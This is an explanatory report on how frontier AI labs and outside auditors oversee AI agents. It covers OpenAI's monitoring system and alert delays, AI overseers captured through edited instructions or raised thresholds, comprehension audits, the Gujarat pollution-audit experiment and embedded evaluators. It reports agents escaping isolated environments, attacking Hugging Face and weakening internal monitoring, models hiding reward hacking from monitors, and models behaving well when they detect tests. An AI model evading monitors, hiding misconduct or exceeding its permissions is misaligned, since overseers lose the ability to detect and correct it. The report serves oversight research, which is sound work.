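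The investigating agent has to discard false alarms so that people don't spend time on them. It can reconstruct what happened and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. A security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

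The comparison with network logs is useful because the logs don't depend on an agent's own account of its work. Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed the year's incidents, would rather rely on detailed logs and conventional analysis than on AI monitors, according to Inc. Russia. He worries that a model might suspect another model is watching and try to deceive the monitor, and he says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored its networks carefully enough. OpenAI's design uses both AI monitors and logs, but it checks most activity against the logs only after an AI system flags it.

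OpenAI's new monitoring system covers much more than the old one. In March 2026, the company described a monitor that reviewed its internal coding agents after their sessions ended (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). It now says that, for models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model can use tools. It says it also monitors most uses of the models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. If these claims are accurate, OpenAI has closed the particular gap that let the July attack go unseen.

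### A live catch and a replay

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

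This breach is the best evidence that the system works, because the monitor had no advance information about it and a person had to respond in real time. But it is a single case that the company reported about itself. The 15-minute alert time also doesn't show whether the monitors missed other breaches.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company believes this would have left enough time to stop the agents.

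Catching an attack in a replay is weaker evidence than catching it live. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this attack, so the replay tested the monitoring on a known case, and another attack might look quite different. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

The replay also tested only the alert, and someone still has to act on it. Because of false alarms, OpenAI sends urgent alerts around the clock only for the training of its most advanced models. For most other activity, it sends them only during working hours, and for internal Codex use it has switched them off.

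The July attack began in an evaluation rather than a training run. If an alert about an evaluation arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, twice the warning time in the replay. Some critical alerts can already pause the activity automatically, which would solve this problem in those cases. OpenAI says it is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

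Detection rates would be more informative than either story. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October post gives no detection rates. The post reports that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors running on two other versions of GPT-5.6, partly because the company had optimised the instructions for Sol. A company that switches its monitor to a new model should therefore measure the detection rate again, even if the new model is more capable.

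Outsiders can't yet fill this gap. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system as it stood on July 21, before the expansion. The count of known incidents also depends on the company, because the framework OpenAI published in September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is voluntary.

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. When agents write most of a company's code, people need to keep separate control over the code that monitors those agents.

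### Monitoring without teaching models to hide

If a company lowers a model's reward when it catches misconduct in training, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. When OpenAI penalised agents in training for revealing misconduct in their written reasoning, some kept exploiting flaws in the scoring but stopped mentioning it.

For this reason, OpenAI doesn't change the reward when a monitor flags something in training, and it keeps the flagged example in the training data. A model that earned a high score by cheating therefore keeps that score. OpenAI in effect accepts that training may reinforce some bad behaviour in return for a better chance of detecting it. Developers can still use what the monitors find to fix the flawed task or scoring system, so that later models have less opportunity to cheat.

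Even without such pressure, written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI says this kind of monitoring depends on the reasoning staying informative and legible, and believes its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

OpenAI's monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reads. This avoids delays, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and an alert takes 15 minutes, the agent can take 150 more actions in the meantime. That delay may be acceptable for a mistake in a draft, which someone can undo, but not for the release of confidential files. A company could require prior approval for the few actions it can't reverse, and monitor the rest asynchronously.

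OpenAI also monitors some customers' use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases from this monitoring to its own human reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Customers who rely on this service therefore need someone to receive the alerts.

### How little of it people read

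A company can monitor nearly all activity while people read almost none of it. Before its expansion, OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. A frontier reasoning model did the reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI escalated at most one session in 10,000.

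Anthropic also has AI systems narrow down the material before people see it. Help Net Security reports that people there read roughly 30 summaries a week. Later in the year, Mint put the figure at about 50 transcripts. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, but one person could manage either workload. The article gives no comparable figures for Google DeepMind.

A person who reads a summary also depends on the AI that wrote it. Summaries were reliable in Treutlein and colleagues' auditing game, but the saboteurs in that game had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Reviewers at a company should therefore still read some of the full transcripts.

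Whether the remaining 0.1% in OpenAI's older figure matters depends on which sessions it includes. If an agent runs a million sessions, 1,000 go unreviewed. If those 1,000 are a random selection, a persistent problem will almost certainly show up in the other 999,000. If they all come from one project, the company has no view of that project. In July, OpenAI's monitors missed a whole category of activity, so a company should report which activity its monitors don't cover, as well as how much.

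OpenAI can estimate what the probes miss from its random 5% sample. In a hypothetical week, the probes pass a million sessions as harmless. The system still sends 50,000 of them to the reviewer model, and the later stages confirm four real problems.

estimated problems that the probes missed = 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80

Without the sample, the company would not know about these 80 problems. The estimate is too low if the later stages also miss problems, since a problem that no stage recognises is not counted. If the later stages recognise only half of the problems they receive, the true number is about 160. The company could plant known problems to measure how many the later stages catch.

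The sample has a 5% chance of including any one session, but if the same problem occurs in 50 sessions, the chance of including at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

### Faults that arise between the parts

A monitoring system can fail even when every part of it does its job. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked for such failures in June 2026. They applied three hazard analysis methods that airlines, nuclear plants and chemical plants have used for decades to an imaginary AI developer. According to Help Net Security, they assembled it from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

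Several of the duties examined had no named owner in the public record. Public documents didn't identify who could pause or restrict a model, who kept the access rules up to date, or who assessed catastrophic risk and filed the quarterly reports on it that California's SB 53 requires from developers. The companies may well have assigned these duties internally without disclosing it. But an outside auditor can't ask the responsible person why a report is late without knowing who that is.

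The researchers found a related imbalance in deployment decisions. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but no named role could withdraw that approval. In the release case, someone could therefore let staff use the new model while the auditors were still checking the test report. If the auditors then discovered the skipped test, it would be unclear who had to withdraw the model.

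Reviews could also come too late. At the time of the analysis, both Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed their coding agents' sessions after they had ended, so a warning could arrive after a person had approved the agent's code and added it to the company's systems. The company could still remove the code, but other work might already depend on it.

New models made the delay worse because they behave differently from the first day, while the monitor applies rules written for the old model until somebody updates them. Staff may also receive a model before the company has finished testing it or built a suitable monitor. The risk is therefore greatest just after a model's internal launch, when the company knows least about it.

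The human reviewers had a different problem, a form of automation bias. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it and may not ask whether the change was a good idea. For example, if an agent writes that it removed a duplicate test, a reviewer may approve the change without checking that the test was a duplicate. Showing the code before the explanation might help, but the experiments on AI advice suggest that it would not be enough.

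Over months, the agents' blind spots can become part of the standard by which people judge their work. Agents write code, tests and documentation that later agents use as examples and reviewers come to regard as normal. If the agents consistently fail to check for a certain kind of error, the tests they write won't check for it either.

The researchers expect many of these weaknesses to develop through decisions that seem sensible at the time. For example, a team might grant an exception to the access rules to meet a deadline, someone might delete a monitoring rule that has only ever produced false alarms, or the company might leave its review requirements unchanged when the number of code changes doubles. Each of these decisions saves time, but together they leave the company less protected than it thinks.

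Because the analysis relied on public descriptions of how the companies' systems should work, it can identify possible failures but cannot show that any happened. One of the methods also assumes that problems arise from people doing their best under pressure, which isn't true of an agent deliberately trying to get around its controls. The researchers suggest that companies publish summary figures in their safety reports and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could then check how often warnings arrive after the code is already in use.

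### Whether people understand what they approve

Even a timely human review has little value if the reviewer doesn't understand the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote both in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

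Outsiders can't see how carefully these companies review that code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. Their data covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter.

People still reviewed most changes. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in 2024. The typical share for changes with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Review fell most clearly among accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, and that share later fell below 30%, though only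 to around 40% in projects that were active throughout.

The reviews themselves became thinner. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its 2024 level for changes without detectable AI use, and to 36% for those with it. Over the same period, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of the total number of comments per contributor:

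2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0

Reviewers therefore seem to be writing about as many comments on each contributor's work as before, or slightly more, but spreading them over almost three times as much code. That would be an oversight gap caused by demand growing while capacity stays about the same. The calculation is approximate because it combines a median with pooled averages.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read code carefully and find nothing to say, or ask an AI questions instead of the author. The projects' contributors may also have used AI without leaving a trace. Companies that train frontier models could have better figures because they have more money and stronger reasons to review code than many open-source projects, or worse figures because they have more agents.

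Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly through comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They then call in the team responsible, at short notice, for an interview of perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain what it built, why it built it that way, how it can fail and what the results showed. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

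The standard requires a team to know its own design, code and process thoroughly and to be familiar with its results. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody understands large AI models well. In the release case, the auditors might ask the testing team which dangerous capabilities it tested for and how it chose the tests. A team that had let an agent assemble the report might discover during the interview that nobody could explain the missing pathogen result.

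If a team fails, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would lead to stronger measures, including withdrawing systems already in use. The team could appeal to a review board, and team members' performance reviews would not suffer. Bodkin and colleagues know of no existing scheme for overseeing frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such a test.

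A company could discover a widespread problem without auditing everything. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits per quarter would give auditors a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%. They could improve these odds by choosing work that shows warning signs, such as code that nobody seems to have opened.

Other research gives some reason to expect such interviews to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The possibility of an interview might therefore make staff read more of what they approve, even though auditors would interview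 only a few teams.

The audits would also slow research down, which is partly their purpose. A company whose agents produce code faster than its staff can understand it would have to slow the agents or hire more people. Companies that are racing each other have a motive to make the interviews easier, and auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may not want to fail its most important team. The interviews also have to come at short notice, because staff could otherwise study the work beforehand.

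A team can also understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. Comprehension audits check only that the people in charge know what they are approving. No company has tried one yet. Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot that would let them improve their grading criteria. A company that failed an audit during the pilot would not have to restrict development or use.

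## How AI-assisted oversight can be captured, and what keeps auditors independent

To capture a human audit team, an executive has to win over, replace or wear down several people, any of whom may talk about it later. An AI overseer is easier to capture because someone with the right permissions can change what it looks for by editing a line of its instructions. It can then follow those instructions perfectly and still serve the interests of the people it should be checking.

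### How an overseer goes quiet

Suppose the release panel's AI overseer is instructed to report every required test that has no result. The executive in charge of launches changes the instruction to "report missing tests that could materially affect the conclusion". The testing team claims that the skipped pathogen test would have changed nothing, and the overseer finds this plausible and doesn't report the missing test. A company can also weaken oversight through its choice of model, since OpenAI found that monitors catch more on some models than on others. It may be able to justify a model on which they catch less by pointing to its budget. Someone who controls the overseer's training could go further and train it to have a secret loyalty.

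Leaders can also influence an AI overseer without changing it, by choosing what it reads. If it can open the finished reports but not the raw logs, it will never find the empty folder. Human reviewers have this problem too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw much more than the public did, but Anthropic supplied all of it. Reviewers can ask about a passage they can see is blacked out, but they won't know to ask for a document nobody mentioned.

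Oversight can also be captured more slowly, through alert thresholds. Many monitors score each session for how suspicious it looks, and somebody decides which scores trigger an alert. Suppose 100,000 sessions a week include 20 real breaches.

| Score that triggers an alert | Breaches flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 18 | 500 | 3% |
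| 80 out of 100 | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| 95 out of 100 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Staff who are tired of false alarms ask for a higher threshold, and each increase makes the monitor look more accurate. At a threshold of 95, two in five alerts are real, but the monitor misses 18 of the 20 breaches. A manager who wants to hide something would make the same request as one who wants to save reviewers' time, so it is hard to infer the motive from the change. OpenAI's decision to switch off urgent alerts for internal use of Codex may well have been sensible. Planting known breaches before and after such a change would show how many more the monitor misses as a result.

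An overseer can also find a real problem but report it to the wrong person. Suppose the software sends each finding to the file's owner, here the head of the testing team, and she marks the missing pathogen test as resolved. The panel never hears about it, and the records look orderly because every finding received an answer.

Outside auditors are also vulnerable because they need money and computing power. If an auditor's AI agents run on free credits from the company, the company can cut the credits after a critical report, and the auditor would see the connection even if nobody mentioned the report. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for assessing risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million raised in six months, so METR could probably have paid for the $400,000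 of model use that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. But only OpenAI could have provided access to its unreleased models.

### When the tools watch the staff

A company that logs everything to catch people stealing its models can search the same logs for people who complain. If the security team asks its AI for a list of employees who behave unlike their colleagues, the list may include a spy, but it may also include an engineer who opened a folder on pathogens on a Sunday, asked a chatbot about whistleblower law and then wrote to a friend at a nonprofit.

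Reading everyone's messages used to take so many people that a company could monitor only a few suspects, and some of the readers might have objected. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly argues that cheap data processing could let government leaders prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale, with fewer officials left to refuse. A note in the article applies part of this argument to companies, where the need for a large staff has also limited what one person at the top can do. Forethought still considers governments a special problem because of their size and their monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

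A company can keep its logs but restrict how they are searched. Security staff could search freely for actions, such as copying a model's weights, but would need approval from someone outside management to search for a named person or for a word like "whistleblower". The system would record every search, and internal audit would read that record. Forethought proposes sending automated flags about suspicious government AI to outside bodies, such as congressional committees, and a company could similarly report unusual searches of its staff to a board committee. Without such limits, better monitoring could weaken oversight, because employees would stop reporting what the monitors miss.

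### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

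Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

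*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new four-part system and left the rest under the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
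2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

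The bonuses did not raise the total cost:

average pay = ¼ × 35,000 + ¼ × 40,000 + ½ × 52,500 = 45,000 rupees

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers unannounced to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, while the back-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking too good. Some plants were much cleaner than the auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors had not measured the dust.

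Across all the pollutants, the new system removed most of the false reports:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Extra readings just below the limit, compared with back-checks | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |

That is an 81% drop in false reports of compliance, though some auditors still understated their readings. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

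Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from more honest auditors joining the new system. Nine firms worked under both in the first year and 15 in the second.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

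Because the plants received all the changes as a package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have only non-experimental evidence that the bonuses had an effect of their own. They think each part depends on the others. Auditors who were paid more but not back-checked could keep inventing readings, and even back-checked auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency unless they were randomly assigned. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

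### What an AI audit could copy

An AI company that picks its own evaluators can favour those who are pleasant to work with, even if it never asks for a favourable report. Random assignment and payment from a central pool would remove that choice, and neither is specific to pollution audits. A public body could assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund that all the large developers pay into.

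Back-checks could work even better for AI than for factories. In Gujarat, each one required a trip to a plant. A second auditor could have AI agents rerun a random fifth of a model's tests, perhaps overnight. If the first auditor falsified five results in a year, the chance that a back-check would cover at least one of them is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If a second auditor checks a random 20% of the tests, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of ten false results. But a single skipped test would have only a 20% chance of being in the sample, so the second auditor should check the most important tests every time. The second auditor's agents should also run on a different model from the first's.

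The accuracy bonuses are harder to copy in AI audits. Two honest teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, so their pay can depend on how closely their measurements match. But honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is safe to release, and if their pay depends on agreeing, they will learn to guess each other's opinions. The bonuses therefore suit the parts of an AI audit that have checkable answers, such as whether a required test took place or how many planted faults the auditor found.

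Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model, and one that rotates between competing developers learns secrets from each. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, while an AI company that invited its auditors can usually end the arrangement.

Audits of AI models would also share one weakness of the Gujarat system. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls properly for the day. A model that detects a test can similarly behave well during it, and a back-check won't reveal this if the model detects the back-check too.

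### AI in financial auditing

In Gujarat, auditors' incentives changed but their tools did not. Large financial audit firms have done nearly the reverse, adopting AI while their clients still pay them. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to measure how many AI workers the 36 largest audit firms employed. When a firm's recent investment in AI was one standard deviation higher, its clients were 5.0% less likely to have to restate their accounts later, and its fees were 0.9% lower. The number of accounting employees fell by 3.6% after three years and 7.1% after four.

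This correlation is modest support for AI as an audit tool. Firms that invest in AI may be better run in other ways, and the evidence predates today's AI agents. It also doesn't rule out capture, because a restatement happens only after someone discovers a mistake. An auditor who became better at overlooking a client's problems could also have fewer restatements. The audit firms also controlled their own tools, which auditors could not do if the AI overseer ran on an AI company's servers.

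Other research in finance suggests that who pays still matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund that work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that, as part of the partnership, Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote the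 use of Claude. Anthropic also said that both companies would invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing new AI products. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Such business could bias an audit even if everyone at Faculty were honest. Suppose a consultancy earns $10 million from an audit and $200 million from other work with the same company. If a harsh report led to the loss of a tenth of that other work, it would cost the consultancy $20 million, twice the audit fee. Most people at the consultancy would know this without a manager telling them.

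Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks much more independent. Since October, six METR researchers have had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

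METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, which makes it harder to invent a reason for hiding a bad finding. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

In its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) commented on all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR judged that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one. Comments like these give readers useful information about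 passages they can't see. The right to comment has limits, however. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research pace knew that most of the best evidence was missing, but they still had to do without it.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of outside evaluator. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, which has employee-level access, is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. Readers of an outside evaluation therefore need to know the evaluator's level.

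Anthropic compares the top level to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic. He says large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people with employee-level access will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another difference is that a bank can't choose its supervisor.

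### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and say

OpenAI began with a smaller trial. From July 21 to August 11, two researchers, Rein from METR and Kaufman from Redwood Research, examined the company's monitoring of its internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several ways agents might have escaped monitoring or exceeded their permissions.

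The evaluators' reporting terms were restrictive. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The company says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Both organisations expect more transparency in future evaluations.

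On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, whose tasks are described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR's two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, whose researchers study models' internal activity, will analyse models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish its findings.

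Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions the team couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the reports' conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Another of Apollo's terms, which could matter more, bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about the skipped pathogen test, Apollo would have to find the empty folder itself or ask OpenAI to confirm that it was empty. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also makes AI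 tools more useful if they can search the records for what an employee described.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible and the investigations valuable, but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI offers its evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

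| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | So far more limited than METR's | So far more limited than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an internal risk team's, with three exclusions | No company veto, and METR can criticise redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
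| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with limits on what staff tell it |

These terms have improved quickly, partly because the evaluators pushed for better ones. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. But the improvements are voluntary, so a company could reverse them in its next agreement.

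### What the companies could lose

The companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. The details that help an evaluator judge a model's risks, such as how the company trained it, may also be what a competitor would most like to know. Evaluators often work with several developers, and their staff may later take jobs at one. A leak could also help criminals get around a model's safeguards. Attackers have targeted at least one evaluator, METR, which disclosed in August that they had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

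Some protections against leaks restrict the evaluators very little. METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Company-issued devices also make it harder to remove files. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because of the risk of leaks, but says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them, subject to internal approval.

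Other protections can interfere with the audit. An escort may prevent theft, but an engineer is unlikely to confide in an evaluator while a company representative listens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For information too sensitive to share even then, they suggest having an AI read it and give the auditors only a summary, though the auditors would still need reasons to trust it.

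### What the law requires

Most of this oversight exists because companies agreed to it. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent external auditors. OpenAI cites the Accord as one reason for its November agreements. Because the Accord is voluntary, a signatory that hired a friendly auditor or ended an unfavorable assessment early would risk embarrassment more than punishment.

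The European Union goes somewhat further. Under its Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access to test them, as Fortune (2026) reports. This is much narrower than access to a company's logs and staff, and it would not have revealed the skipped test in the release case.

State law could regulate auditors as well as companies. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. That would help with an auditor who lies, but registration doesn't change who chooses or pays the auditor, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, but the FRONTIER Act would replace it along with others, so companies can't be sure which state duties will last.

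Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an invited evaluator, but they usually come after the damage and take years. In November, for example, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Making capture harder

An auditor's funding should come from someone who can't withdraw it after an unfavorable report. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to use standard terms so that they can't shop for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

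Donations are one alternative to fees, but donors have interests too. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote such audits, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage told The Decoder that these donors "would like to see more accountability". They may be the right people to pay for it, but some probably own shares in the companies that AVERI wants others to audit. A compulsory levy paid into a central pool would be harder for any one company or donor to influence, and is the closest of these models to what worked in Gujarat.

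The problem of who controls the overseer's settings is easier to fix. A company could require an embedded evaluator or the head of internal audit to co-sign any change to an AI overseer's model, instructions, inputs or alert threshold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes having an internal chief audit executive work with outside auditors and give them different levels of access. The outside auditors could also plant test breaches without warning the engineers.

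The company would still own the computers, so it could give the overseer doctored records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much auditors must take on trust, and only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible. A second signature would therefore stop a manager from quietly adjusting a threshold, but it would not stop a company determined to falsify its records.

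Sending findings to several people makes them harder to bury. Suppose that each recipient has a 30% chance of suppressing a finding and a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With one recipient, the finding disappears 30% of the time. With three,

chance that all three suppress it = 0.3³ = 2.7%

chance that at least one leaks it = 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

Most of the benefit comes from choosing recipients who don't depend on each other, because three executives with the same boss may act as one. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to the public. In the release case, the head of testing could then still answer the finding about the skipped test but could no longer close it alone.

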